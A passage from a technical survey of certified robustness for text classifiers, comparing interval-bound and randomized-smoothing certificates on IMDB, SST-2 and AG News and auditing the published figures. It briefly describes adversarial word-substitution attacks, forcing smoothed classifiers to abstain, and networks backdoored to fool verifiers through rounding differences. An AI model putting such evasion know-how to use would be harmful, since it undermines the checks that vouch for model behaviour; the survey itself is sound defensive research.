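A deterministic certificate has no sampling error, but the error probability of a randomized certificate can be made tiny with relatively few extra samples, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of that probability. In SAFER's test with two classes, 5,000 samples give an error probability of 1% and an extra lead of 0.046. Keeping the same extra lead with an error probability of one in a million takes about 13,700 samples. For 99% confidence that all 1,250 certificates in the test set are valid at once, an error probability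 of 0.01/1,250 per text is enough, which takes about 11,700 samples per text.

A method can also keep the same number of samples and require a larger lead. At 5,000 samples, lowering the error probability to one in a million raises SAFER's extra lead from 0.046 to 0.076. Only texts near the threshold lose their certificates. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to the error probability.

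Precision costs far more than confidence. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that an estimate within ε of the true share, with error probability δ, needs more than

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. Halving ε quadruples the sample. For an error probability of 1%, an accuracy of one percentage point takes about 26,500 samples, and an accuracy of a tenth of a point takes about 2.6 million. The exact binomial bound is cheaper near unanimity, where the gap between its ceiling and 100% shrinks in proportion to the number of votes.

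Yang and colleagues apply this formula to a different quantity, the share of a text's permitted variants that a model classifies correctly. Even a confident estimate of that share is not a certificate, because an attacker can find the rare variants that the model misclassifies. In more than 90% of the sets of variants they examined, a random variant had a better than 90% chance of being classified correctly. Yet an attack on BERT succeeded on more than 89.7% of IMDB reviews while changing 4.5 words on average. Smoothing also samples at random, but its certificate covers every allowed attack.

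More samples reduce only the sampling error, so they do not fix an invalid condition, such as RanMASK's with β set to the average vote share. The votes must also be independent. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes a base classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and the other afterwards. Any sample taken within the first million calls would be unanimous, and the resulting certificate would be worthless.

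### The ideal classifier and the deployed one

The certificate applies to an ideal smoothed classifier that uses exact vote shares. A deployed system must estimate them again for each text it receives, including attacked texts. The certificate guarantees that the correct class stays ahead after an attack, but the lead may be too small for a sample to detect.

In the "good film" example, an attack could leave as few as eight of the 15 possible copies positive. The ideal classifier would still return the positive class, with 53% of the votes. A deployed system that took a simple majority of 100 sampled votes would return the negative class about 22% of the time. If it instead applied Cohen and colleagues' prediction rule to the same 100 votes, with an error probability of 0.001, it would almost never return the wrong class but would abstain more than 99% of the time. With 1,000 votes it would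 still abstain about 89% of the time, and it would need about 7,100 votes to return the correct class 99% of the time.

These figures describe the worst base classifier the certificate allows for, and a real one would usually lose fewer votes. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could force abstentions at a high rate without leaving the certified region. How much this matters depends on the application. For example, a moderation system could send abstentions to human reviewers, but an attacker could then overload them.

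Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a minimum lead after the attack. For SAFER, this would mean requiring a lead of more than 2q + m before the attack, where m is the lead that must remain after it. With m = 0.2, the correct class would keep at least 60% of the votes against one rival, and a deployed system with 1,000 votes would abstain about once in a thousand runs. However, fewer inputs would be certified. "Good film" would no longer qualify because it would need a lead above 1.0.

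Deterministic verifiers avoid this problem because they certify the network that the system actually runs.

### Rounding errors and other assumptions

Deterministic certificates also depend on assumptions. The proofs use exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the results of most operations. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, show that this rounding can invalidate both randomized and deterministic certificates.

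Jin and colleagues tested classifiers of handwritten digits, whose certificates cover any change to an image up to a stated size. Their attack finds a change that flips the prediction, then runs the verifier on changes of that size. β-CROWN, a component of the α,β-CROWN verifier, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 such images. A mixed-integer solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 on a normally trained network. A related attack on randomized smoothing succeeded on up to 21% of images, although the stated error probability was 0.1%. Jin and colleagues measured the size of each change in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

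This attack depends on changes that lie almost exactly at the certified limit, and an attacker who picks words from a fixed list cannot adjust a change so finely. Rounding in the verifier can affect a word substitution certificate only if the final bound falls extremely close to the threshold, which should rarely happen by accident.

Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This suits IBP, which already carries both limits through the network. On linear classifiers, the interval arithmetic reduced their attack's success rate to zero. They warn that subtracting a small fixed safety margin is not sound in general, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data. Voráček and Hein likewise conclude that deterministic verifiers can be made sound, and note that developers often do this.

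A verifier that rounds correctly may still certify a slightly different network from the deployed one, because different hardware or software can add the same numbers in a different order or use a different precision. In single precision, 100 million plus 1 minus 100 million gives 0, but 100 million minus 100 million plus 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with backdoors that exploit these differences. Every verifier tested missed the backdoor in at least two of the networks. These networks were designed to fool verifiers, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary networks would cause a problem.

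Rounding affects Gaussian smoothing in another way, because a noisy number can retain traces of the original. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that subtracts a fixed number *a* from its input, adds *a* again and checks whether the result equals the input exactly. In exact arithmetic every input would pass, but in floating-point arithmetic noisy copies of *a* pass almost every time and noisy copies of 0 pass only 46% of the time. For *a* = 0.82, smoothing certified that every input within 1.26 of *a* has the same class as *a*, even though 0 is within that distance and the smoothed classifier gives it a different class.

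A proposed sound sampling procedure adds almost no computation for images, whose pixels take a limited set of values. For the ordinary classifiers tested, its certificates were very similar to the standard ones. CISS adds Gaussian noise to the encoder's outputs, so its proof has the same gap, and fixing it would probably require first rounding those outputs to a fixed grid. SAFER and RanMASK avoid the gap because they draw words or positions from finite lists. Rounding inside their base classifiers doesn't invalidate their guarantees, which hold for any function of the altered text.

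Software errors are a further risk for both families. Anyone can check a successful attack by running the classifier on the altered text, but a report that no attack exists is much harder to check and, as Yang and colleagues point out, may result from a bug in the verifier. In randomized smoothing, for example, RanMASK's published algorithm appears to overstate its certificates by one word.

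## Certified accuracy on IMDB and other reviews

Three papers compare the certified accuracy of IBP and randomized smoothing on reviews under an all-words attack, with conflicting results. In 2020, Ye and colleagues reported better results for smoothing on IMDB. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported that a version of IBP beat the same smoothing method by more than 15 points, using smoothing figures that Zhao and colleagues had produced in the intervening years.

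### Smoothing ahead of IBP

Ye and colleagues tested SAFER and two versions of IBP on random samples of 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon reviews. Each word's substitution set contained every word whose vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original word's vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1. Ye and colleagues did not apply Jia and colleagues' limit of eight substitutes per word. SAFER's smoothing sets had up to 100 words.

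| Method | Model | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Jia and colleagues' version | CNN | 79.74% | 14.00% |
| IBP, Huang and colleagues' version | CNN | 78.74% | 12.36% |
| SAFER | CNN | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| SAFER | CNN that reads characters | 82.03% | – |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% | – |

With a CNN on IMDB, SAFER's lead over the better IBP version is 1.42 points, or about 18 reviews. A different sample of reviews could have erased it. When the smoothing sets held up to 250 words instead of 100, SAFER certified 79.98%, only 0.24 points more than IBP. Correcting for false certificates lowers SAFER's figure to 79.7%, which would remove the lead. On this evidence, the two methods are about equal when both use a CNN.

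Most of SAFER's advantage over IBP comes from being able to use a better model. Replacing the CNN with BERT accounts for 6.2 of the 7.6 points between IBP and SAFER with BERT. Ye and colleagues kept BERT's pre-trained layers fixed and trained only the top layer on randomly altered reviews. The resulting certified accuracy is less than four points below the 91% that an ordinary BERT scored on unaltered reviews.

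The 10.9-point gap on Amazon is far too large to be sampling error, but all the figures are low. The reviews fall into five classes, so a classifier that always returned the most common class would have a certified accuracy of at least 20%, since no substitution could change its answer. Both IBP networks did worse than this, and SAFER did at most five points better. Ye and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for Amazon, so it is unclear whether the networks failed mainly at classifying the reviews or at certifying them.

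### The order reverses

Wang and colleagues used Jia and colleagues' substitution sets, with at most eight substitutes per word. They tested on the standard test sets for IMDB (25,000 reviews) and Yelp (38,000 positive and negative reviews of businesses). Their main method combines IBP training with EIBC, which trains the word vectors so that substitutes lie close together.

| Method | Model | IMDB | Yelp |
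|---|---|---|---|
| EIBC with IBP training | CNN | 84.78% | 93.66% |
| IBP, retuned | CNN | 76.73% | 88.72% |
| CISS | BERT | 75.25% | 90.47% |
| EIBC with ordinary training | CNN | 72.37% | 89.51% |
| SAFER | BERT | 69.20% | 80.63% |
| IBP, Jia and colleagues' version | CNN | 67.83% | 85.94% |

EIBC with IBP training is 15.6 points ahead of SAFER on IMDB and 13.0 points ahead on Yelp. Even without EIBC, the retuned IBP network beats SAFER by 7.5 points on IMDB and 8.1 points on Yelp.

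Wang and colleagues copied the SAFER and CISS rows from Zhao and colleagues rather than running the methods themselves, and for CISS they used the figures from the quicker 300-copy setting. The main setting gives CISS 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, which puts it almost level with the retuned IBP network on IMDB and about two points ahead of it on Yelp. EIBC with IBP training still leads on both.

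In their original comparison, Zhao and colleagues also use Jia and colleagues' substitution sets, but without the language-model filter. They report accuracy under ASCC, an attack that searches blends of the substitutes' word vectors and then converts the result into real words.

| Method | Model | IMDB, certified | IMDB, under attack | Yelp, certified | Yelp, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
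| IBP | CNN | 68.60% | 74.80% | 83.81% | 84.45% |
| SAFER | BERT | 69.20% | 69.20% | 80.63% | 80.63% |
| CISS | BERT | 76.45% | 78.29% | 90.58% | 91.72% |
| No defence | BERT | – | 5.68% | – | 50.09% |

The attack figures help distinguish robust networks from those that are merely easy to certify. On IMDB, the certified accuracy of CISS is higher than the IBP network's accuracy under attack, so CISS must be more robust than this IBP network, and loose interval bounds cannot explain the difference. The same holds on Yelp, by a wider margin.

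The same reasoning applies to EIBC. Under the genetic attack, the retuned IBP network was 74.9% accurate on 1,000 IMDB reviews, about ten points below the certified accuracy of EIBC with IBP training. That is also below the network's own certified accuracy of 76.73%, which would be impossible if Wang and colleagues had computed both on the same reviews. The smaller sample for the attack probably explains this, so a difference of two points means little in tests of this size.

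### How much tuning matters

SAFER and IBP had nearly the same certified accuracy on IMDB in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. IBP was clearly ahead on IMDB only after Wang and colleagues retuned it. Papers report at least five certified accuracies for Jia and colleagues' method with a CNN on IMDB.

| Who reports it | Substitution sets | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Up to eight neighbours, with language-model filter | 74.2% |
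| Ye and colleagues | All words with similarity of at least 0.8 | 79.74% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Up to eight neighbours, no filter | 68.60% |
| Wang and colleagues, original version | Up to eight neighbours | 67.83% |
| Wang and colleagues, retuned | Up to eight neighbours | 76.73% |

Dropping the language-model filter gives the attacker more substitutes, so it can only lower a given network's certified accuracy. This may be why Zhao and colleagues report a lower figure than Jia and colleagues.

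The last two rows differ by 8.9 points although the attacker is the same. Wang and colleagues changed the original method by using a larger CNN with filters of three widths and keeping more of the words in each review. They also lowered the learning rate gradually instead of stopping training early, and raised the final weight on the worst-case loss from 0.8 to 1.

In separate tests, retuned IBP still certified 76.00% with the smaller CNN and 76.16% with the smaller vocabulary, so the training settings must account for most of the 8.9-point gain. EIBC added another 8.1 points, so better tuning of IBP raised certified accuracy about as much as switching to EIBC did.

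The vocabulary matters more for EIBC. Wang and colleagues kept the words that the attacker could not replace, which Jia and colleagues had deleted, because some short Yelp reviews would otherwise have had no words left. With the smaller vocabulary, EIBC with IBP training certified 82.40% on IMDB instead of 84.78%. Its lead over IBP shrank from 8.1 to 6.2 points, so nearly a quarter of the lead depended on the irreplaceable words.

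### Why SAFER fell from 87.35% to 69.20%

SAFER with BERT scored 18 points lower on IMDB in Zhao and colleagues' test than in Ye and colleagues' test. The best-documented difference between the tests is the substitution sets. Zhao and colleagues say they used Jia and colleagues' table for every method and describe it as "more complicated" than SAFER's. Neither paper gives the average number of substitutes per word, so it is unknown how much the sets differ in size.

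Sets with a limit of eight are harder to defend against than sets with no limit, possibly because Ye and colleagues also processed their word vectors with "all-but-the-top", a method that removes components most word vectors share. This tends to make words less similar to one another, so fewer pairs may have reached the threshold of 0.8. That would make their sets smaller on average, but they did not report this.

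Adding synonym pairs to the table can hurt SAFER more than IBP, because SAFER builds its smoothing sets from chains of substitutes. If two synonym groups have 80 words each and smoothing sets are limited to 100 words, every word's smoothing set is its whole group, so substitutions do not affect the vote shares. A single new pair linking the groups merges them into one group of 160, which exceeds the limit. The words then get smoothing sets that overlap only partly, and the random copies mix words from both original groups. For IBP, the new pair enlarges only the boxes of its two words.

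This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that SAFER's smoothing sets connect too many unrelated words. Their supporting curve, which shows clean accuracy falling from 96% to 82%, probably describes Yelp, since an ordinary BERT scores only about 92% on IMDB. If so, it fits SAFER's certified accuracy of 80.63% on Yelp well, and nearly all the loss would come from lower clean accuracy rather than from certification. The explanation is plausible for IMDB but has less direct support.

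SAFER's accuracy under the ASCC attack equals its certified accuracy to two decimal places on both datasets, so it doesn't help to settle this. The figures would be close if nearly every smoothing set covered a whole synonym group, but such an exact match on both datasets makes it more likely that Zhao and colleagues reused the certified figures in the attack table.

Two other documented differences are too small to matter much. Zhao and colleagues used an error probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, which raises the extra lead SAFER's test requires from 0.046 to 0.055 with 5,000 copies per review. The earlier paper's choice of 1,250 test reviews could account for about two points.

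Training and the limit on smoothing sets could matter more, but Zhao and colleagues do not say how much of BERT they trained or which limit they used for SAFER. Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 had lowered SAFER's certified accuracy by 16 points with a CNN. A limit that suited the old table may have been a poor choice for the new one.

IBP also lost 11 points between the two papers, and retuning recovered most of them. Retuning might help SAFER in the same way. A fair test would run SAFER with BERT on Jia and colleagues' table and try several limits, but none of these papers reports such a test.

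### When the model changes with the method

The published figures leave many combinations of method and model untested. The table shows certified accuracy on IMDB, with CISS in its main setting.

| Substitution sets | Method | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | IBP | 79.74% | – |
| Ye and colleagues | SAFER | 81.16% | 87.35% |
| Jia and colleagues | IBP | 67.83% to 76.73% | – |
| Jia and colleagues | EIBC with IBP | 84.78% | – |
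| Jia and colleagues | SAFER | – | 69.20% |
| Jia and colleagues | CISS | – | 76.45% |

On Jia and colleagues' substitution sets, every deterministic figure comes from a CNN and every smoothing figure comes from a system with BERT, so the architecture and pre-training differ along with the certification method. Zhao and colleagues tried IBP with BERT but list no result because the bounds became too loose to use, so those missing figures would be hard to obtain. Figures for smoothing with a CNN are also missing, but would be easy to produce.

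For this attacker and these datasets, a complete system built on a small CNN with specially trained word vectors certifies more reviews than either BERT system, so a large pre-trained model is not necessary for high certified accuracy on reviews. Wang and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion.

This does not show that interval bounds give better certificates than voting, because EIBC changes the word vectors, and a smoothing method could use better vectors too. CISS would be the natural candidate, since its certificate depends on how far substitutes can move the output of an IBP encoder, and bringing their vectors closer together should shorten that distance. SAFER would gain less directly because its condition depends on how much the smoothing sets overlap, so better vectors could help only by making the base classifier's votes more consistent.

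BERT also has only a small advantage over a CNN on IMDB. Jia and colleagues' CNN classified 89% of unaltered reviews correctly after ordinary training, compared with 91% for BERT in Ye and colleagues' test. A certification method that requires a CNN therefore starts only about two points behind one that can use BERT. The gap would be larger on a task where pre-training matters more.

Each of the three papers also ranks its own method first, against baselines trained by competitors rather than by the baselines' developers. The retuned IBP result suggests that this can change certified accuracy by several points, so gaps of that size between papers are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

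### Attack accuracies under the name of certificates

Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, and Bouri and colleagues report one of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers. Both figures come from particle swarm optimisation (PSO), an attack that keeps a group of altered texts and repeatedly moves them towards the most harmful ones found so far, so they do not belong in this comparison.

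The 84.3% cannot serve as a guarantee, as other attacks on the same networks show. On 1,000 test reviews, Bouri and Saoud's bidirectional LSTM scored 84.3% under PSO, 77.8% under the genetic attack and 76.8% under PWWS. Each attack has its own source of synonyms, so the scores measure robustness to different substitutions. The genetic attack uses counter-fitted vectors, as Jia and colleagues' substitution sets do. If the attack draws on the same sets, the network's robust accuracy is at most about 78%, and no valid certificate could reach 84.3%.

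Scores in the later paper can exceed clean accuracy because Bouri and colleagues count only texts classified correctly before the attack. On IMDB, their CNN scores 92.3% under PSO but classifies only 79.4% of unaltered reviews correctly. The product of the two, about 73%, estimates the share of all reviews that the CNN still classifies correctly under attack.

This changes the ranking. The comparison table in Bouri and colleagues repeats the baseline scores from the 2025 paper unchanged. According to that paper, the attacks ran on randomly chosen test texts, whether or not the model had classified them correctly. The table below puts the IMDB results on the same scale.

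| Network | Attack | Bouri and Saoud | Bouri and colleagues, as reported | Bouri and colleagues, share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | PWWS | 76.3% | 80.3% | 63.8% |
| CNN | Genetic | 76.6% | 83.0% | 65.9% |
| CNN | PSO | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | PWWS | 76.8% | 86.1% | 76.1% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Genetic | 77.8% | 85.6% | 75.7% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | PSO | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |

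The conversion reverses the newer method's reported advantage in all six rows. It does the same on Yahoo! Answers, where the CNN's reported gain of 23.4 points under PSO becomes a loss of about 10 points.

A certificate is sometimes misread as a guarantee against every attack. Ye and colleagues ran the TextFooler attack on an ordinary BERT and argued that SAFER, with its certified accuracy of 87.35%, must score at least that high under the same attack. Bouri and Saoud list SAFER at 9.5% under TextFooler on IMDB. Both figures can be correct, because the certificate covers the smoothed classifier only against words in the stated substitution sets, and TextFooler with its default settings can choose other words. The test may also have attacked the base classifier without the vote.

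#### What the derivative bounds prove

Both papers contain valid bounds. The growth bound of Bouri and Saoud limits the change in output i to the sum over j of M_ij|δ_j|, where M_ij caps the slope of output i in input coordinate j and δ_j is the change in that coordinate. In principle, a verifier could use this bound to certify a review by adding up the largest possible changes from all replaceable words, carrying the result through to the class scores, and checking whether the correct class still scores highest. Neither paper reports how many reviews would pass this test.

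For a CNN, the growth bound would probably certify fewer reviews than IBP. The network applies each filter to short runs of words and keeps only the largest response. Suppose a filter covers three words, a review has 60 replaceable words, and replacing any one of them changes a response by at most 0.1. Then no response, including the largest, can change by more than 0.3, and IBP gives this limit. The growth bound adds the contributions of all 60 words, so it allows a change of 6.

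For an LSTM, the bound covers only one step. Replacing a word early in a review changes the internal state at every later step, so a certificate would have to combine the bounds over the whole text. Bouri and colleagues calculate their training penalty only for the last step in each direction.

Bouri and colleagues add limits T_ijk on the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their bound on the change in output i is

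Σ M_ij|δ_j| + ½ Σ T_ijk|δ_j||δ_k|.

This guarantee can never be tighter than the earlier one, although the paper presents it as tighter. The entries M_ij already limit the slopes everywhere in the allowed region, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second sum can only increase it.

Second derivatives would help if the first sum used the actual slopes at the original text. Suppose an output depends on one coordinate, with a slope that is 0.5 at the original text and never above 2, and a second derivative of at most 1. If a substitution moves the coordinate by 0.4, the first-order bound is 0.8 and the published second-order bound is 0.88. Using the actual slope would reduce the second-order bound to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28.

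## Certified accuracy on SST-2, AG News and entailment

Reviews are the only texts on which several papers have compared deterministic and randomized methods under the same attack. The published certificates for the shorter texts of SST-2, AG News and SNLI mostly guarantee different things. Deterministic methods have certified models on SST-2 and SNLI against synonym substitution, while most word-level results on AG News come from smoothing.

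### SST-2

Wang and colleagues certified convolutional networks on SST-2 against the all-words attack they had used for reviews. Jia and colleagues' version of IBP certified 66.17% of sentences and the retuned version 69.15%. EIBC, which trains the word vectors to keep substitutes close together, certified 66.86% with ordinary training and 76.95% with IBP training.

These figures come from SST-2's development set of 872 sentences. The best result beats retuned IBP by 68 sentences, too many to be chance. Retuning alone gained only 26 sentences, or 3.0 points, compared with 8.9 points on IMDB.

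The best certified accuracy on SST-2 is almost eight points below the best on IMDB, although the attacker has far fewer words to replace. This is partly because single sentences are harder to classify than whole reviews. Huang and colleagues' ordinary CNN classified 84.8% of unaltered SST sentences correctly, while Jia and colleagues' reached 89% on IMDB.

This comparison includes no published SST-2 score for SAFER or CISS. SAFER's absence is surprising because short sentences suit its certificate. If every replaceable word has an overlap of 0.95, SAFER can certify at most 13 replaceable words, and many 20-word sentences have fewer. The transformer verifiers tested on SST sentences mostly measure how far a word vector may move, so their results can't substitute for certified accuracy against word substitution.

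#### Three synonyms or three typos

Huang and colleagues studied attacks with fixed budgets on the same collection of sentences. They trained small CNNs in four ways and checked every permitted variant, so the table gives exact robust accuracy. The word-level attack may replace three words with synonyms, and the character-level attack may replace three characters with neighbours on the keyboard.

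| Training | Clean, word model | Three synonyms | Clean, character model | Three typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 69.8% | 79.8% | 10.3% |
| Data augmentation | 85.4% | 71.6% | 79.8% | 13.7% |
| Training on attacks | 85.0% | 74.6% | 79.0% | 25.8% |
| Certified training with IBP | 81.7% | 76.5% | 74.2% | 73.1% |

Certified training raised robust accuracy against three synonyms by 6.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points. It raised robust accuracy against typos by almost 63 points. The difference in gains probably comes from the number of variants, which was at most 5,136 per sentence for synonyms and more than 1.4 million for typos.

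Huang and colleagues plot the shares that IBP itself verified but do not give the numbers. For three synonyms, the share cannot exceed the robust accuracy of 76.5%.

The 76.5% and Wang and colleagues' 76.95% are for very different attacks, though the figures are close. The first attack allows three synonyms from a paraphrase database, and the second allows every word to be replaced from lists of neighbouring word vectors.

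#### Masking a short sentence

RanMASK certifies predictions on SST-2 and AG News against arbitrary word replacements. Zeng and colleagues used RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pre-trained variant of BERT, as the base classifier and tested 1,000 texts from each dataset. They report the median number of replacements certified, ranking misclassified texts below those certified for zero replacements. A median of two therefore means that certified accuracy is at least 50% for two changed words and below 50% for three.

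The published algorithm appears to count one word too many, so the table gives each median as reported and with that word removed.

| Masking rate | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, median | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91.2% | 1, corrected to 0 | 96.2% | 1, corrected to 0 |
| 60% | 84.3% | 1, corrected to 0 | 95.7% | 2, corrected to 1 |
| 70% | 83.3% | 2, corrected to 1 | 94.5% | 2, corrected to 1 |
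| 80% | 81.4% | 2, corrected to 1 | 92.0% | 3, corrected to 2 |
| 90% | 49.6% | none | 91.1% | 5, corrected to 4 |

Even the corrected medians rely on RanMASK's estimate of β, which does not support a guarantee. With β set to the safe value of 1, certifying one changed word at a masking rate of 80% requires about 70% of the votes instead of 62.5%. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many sentences fall between these thresholds. The valid median on SST-2 is therefore at most one word, and reaching it lowers clean accuracy by about ten points.

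Masking works worse on SST-2 because its short sentences have little redundancy. If a 20-word sentence has only one word that reveals its sentiment, a masking rate of 90% leaves two words visible and hides that word in 90% of the copies. If a 43-word news text has ten words that point to its topic, the same rate leaves about four words visible, and about 67% of the copies still show at least one of the ten. The base classifier can learn to sort such copies by topic, but on SST-2 it did no better than guessing.

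Attack results fit this explanation. On AG News, RanMASK's accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 30.4% for texts of 11 to 20 words to 66.3% for texts of more than 50. Zeng and colleagues found no such trend on SST-2 and suggest that longer review sentences do not contain many more sentiment words. They used a masking rate of only 30% on SST-2, so the results for the two datasets are not directly comparable.

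The shortest texts are hard to certify against even one changed word. Masking cannot certify a two-word text, because a changed word appears in half the copies even when each copy keeps only one word visible. In a three-word text with one word visible, the correct class needs more than 83.3% of the votes to withstand one change.

### AG News

The deterministic results on AG News concern typos, so they do not show how many texts IBP could certify against word substitutions. Huang and colleagues allowed two changed characters per text, which gives up to 260,282 variants. After certified training, their CNN classified 87.6% of unaltered texts correctly and 87.1% under every permitted pair of typos. With ordinary training, robust accuracy was 65.1%. For the certified network, IBP's bounds were very close to the exhaustive result. A small CNN can therefore be both accurate and easy to verify against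 typos on this dataset.

#### Certificates from differential privacy

Smoothing methods have certified AG News against synonyms as well as arbitrary words, and some of them borrow their proofs from differential privacy. This is a way of adding randomness to a calculation so that a small change in the input can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor. Suppose one step by the attacker changes every probability by a factor of at most e^ε. After D steps, the top class's vote share has fallen to no less than p_A × e^(−Dε), and the runner-up's has risen to no more than p_B × e^(Dε). The top class is sure to stay ahead if

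D < ln(p_A/p_B) / (2ε).

WordDP (2021) uses differential privacy to certify classifiers against synonym substitution. The later AG News comparisons described here do not include it as a baseline.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses similar reasoning but chooses random replacements differently. SAFER draws all candidates with equal probability, whereas Text-CRS ranks them by similarity to the original word and draws closer ones more often. In its "staircase" distribution, each rank is e^(−ε) times as likely as the one before it, where ε is 5 divided by the size of the word list. Zhang and colleagues argue that equal probabilities are unrealistic because "excellent" is a more natural replacement for "good" than "admirable".

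The certificate limits the total number of ranks that the attacker may move, added up over all the words. In their example, replacing "good" with "excellent" uses one rank and replacing it with "admirable" uses four. The allowed total is the larger of the limit above and

−ln(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε.

With a list of 50 words, ε is 0.1. If the correct class has 99% of the votes and a single rival has the rest, the second formula allows a total of 39 ranks. The attacker could replace 39 words with their closest synonyms, or nine words with their fourth-closest.

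Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 copies per text and an error probability of 0.1%. With these settings and a list of 50 words, a unanimous vote certifies about 89 ranks in total, or roughly two per word in a 43-word news text. Covering eight ranks in every position would require 344 ranks. This is possible with a list of 250 words, but the correct class would need about 99.95% of the votes.

The proof also appears to have a gap, because it treats an attack as a shift along the original word's ranked list. A deployed system receives only the altered text, so it would draw replacements for "admirable" from that word's own list, which may have a different order and lack some of the words listed for "good". The limit of e^ε per rank is then not guaranteed to hold. SAFER avoids this problem by measuring how much the two words' smoothing sets overlap.

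#### Text-CRS against SAFER

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 500 AG News texts, using the same synonyms and list sizes for SAFER and Text-CRS. The table gives their reported certified accuracies against word substitution. They ran CISS only with BERT, at CISS's own low, medium and high noise levels.

| Base classifier | Noise (list size) | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
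| LSTM | Low (50) | 86.4% | – | 88.8% |
| LSTM | Medium (100) | 85.2% | – | 88.6% |
| LSTM | High (250) | 83.2% | – | 87.0% |
| BERT | Low (50) | 92.0% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| BERT | Medium (100) | 89.2% | 86.8% | 92.0% |
| BERT | High (250) | 87.2% | 85.6% | 91.2% |

An ordinary BERT classified 93.68% of unaltered texts correctly, and the best certified accuracies are within two points of that. Text-CRS has higher certified accuracy than SAFER in every row. With BERT, the difference is four texts out of 500 at the lowest noise level and 20 at the highest.

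Text-CRS's advantage is less consistent on the other datasets. SAFER is 0.2 points ahead on Amazon reviews with an LSTM at low noise, and CISS is 5.2 points ahead on IMDB at high noise. These two results are exceptions to Zhang and colleagues' claim that Text-CRS beats both methods in all settings.

A more serious problem is that the Text-CRS figures are reported without a number of ranks or changed words. They are usually highest at the lowest noise level, where the certificates are smallest, which suggests that they count every correctly classified text with a certificate of any size. If the SAFER figures refer to its usual all-words guarantee, SAFER certified slightly fewer texts against a much stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues also plot certified accuracy against the number of ranks, and it falls as the number rises. The comparison with SAFER shows that ranked replacements make texts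 easier to classify under noise, but it does not establish that they give better certificates.

#### What the average of 81.7% covers

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% for Text-CRS, which they describe as a 64% improvement over earlier methods. The 81.7% matches the mean of five averages, one for each of five attacks on the three datasets.

| Attack | What it changes | SAFER | Text-CRS |
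|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Replaces words with synonyms | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| WordReorder | Changes the order of words | no certificate | 86.9% |
| SynonymInsert | Inserts synonyms of words in the text | no certificate | 79.3% |
| BAE-Insert | Inserts words predicted by BERT | no certificate | 77.1% |
| InputReduction | Deletes words | no certificate | 77.1% |

Of the five attacks, only TextFooler substitutes words, and Text-CRS leads SAFER by 1.5 points on it. The 64-point gap comes from counting SAFER as 0% on the other four, which lowers its average to 17.3%. Text-CRS does cover more kinds of change than SAFER. It handles reordering by shuffling words, insertion by shuffling words and adding Gaussian noise to the word vectors, and deletion by shuffling words and removing some at random.

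Zhang and colleagues selected altered texts that had already fooled an ordinary model and tested whether the smoothed classifier labelled them correctly and issued a certificate. Each certificate covers changes to the altered text, but does not guarantee that the original text would withstand every attack of the same type. The 81.7% is therefore not certified accuracy on ordinary test inputs.

#### Edits of any kind

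The clearest comparison on AG News is in *CERT-ED*, which tests its random deletion against RanMASK's random masking on all 7,600 test texts. Both smoothing methods use RoBERTa as the base classifier, the same training procedure and the same number of copies.

| Method, altering 80% of words | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 93.91% | 2 words | Replacements |
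| CERT-ED | 93.33% | 2 words | Replacements, insertions and deletions |

The reported certified accuracy of both methods is therefore at least 50% for two changed words and below 50% for three. An undefended RoBERTa was 94.84% accurate, so the loss of clean accuracy is small.

Their vote thresholds explain the equal medians. If all the remaining votes could go to one other class, CERT-ED needs 86% of the votes to certify two edits and 98.8% to certify three. When β is 1, independent masking at the same rate needs the same shares to certify replacements alone. CERT-ED therefore covers insertions and deletions without needing a larger share of the votes, provided that the base classifier handles deleted words as well as masked ones.

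*CERT-ED* also compares the guarantees by counting the texts each one covers. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the median RanMASK certificate covers about 1.8 × 10^12 variants of a news text, and the median CERT-ED certificate covers at least 2.5 times as many.

AG News is the only one of five datasets on which RanMASK kept the higher clean accuracy. It also has the shortest texts, averaging 38 words. *CERT-ED* suggests that masking has an advantage there because it preserves the length of the text, which may be informative. On long texts, the many mask symbols may confuse the base classifier.

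*CERT-ED* excludes Text-CRS from its comparison on the grounds that Text-CRS certifies robustness to zero arbitrary edits for any text longer than two words. A certificate for a given number of edits must hold for every text within that many edits, and Text-CRS covers only some of them.

TextFooler may change more words than a two-word certificate covers. When CERT-ED and RanMASK each altered 90% of the words, the attack lowered CERT-ED's accuracy from 92.0% to 56.1% and RanMASK's from 91.7% to 48.5%.

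### Five arbitrary words or a synonym for every word

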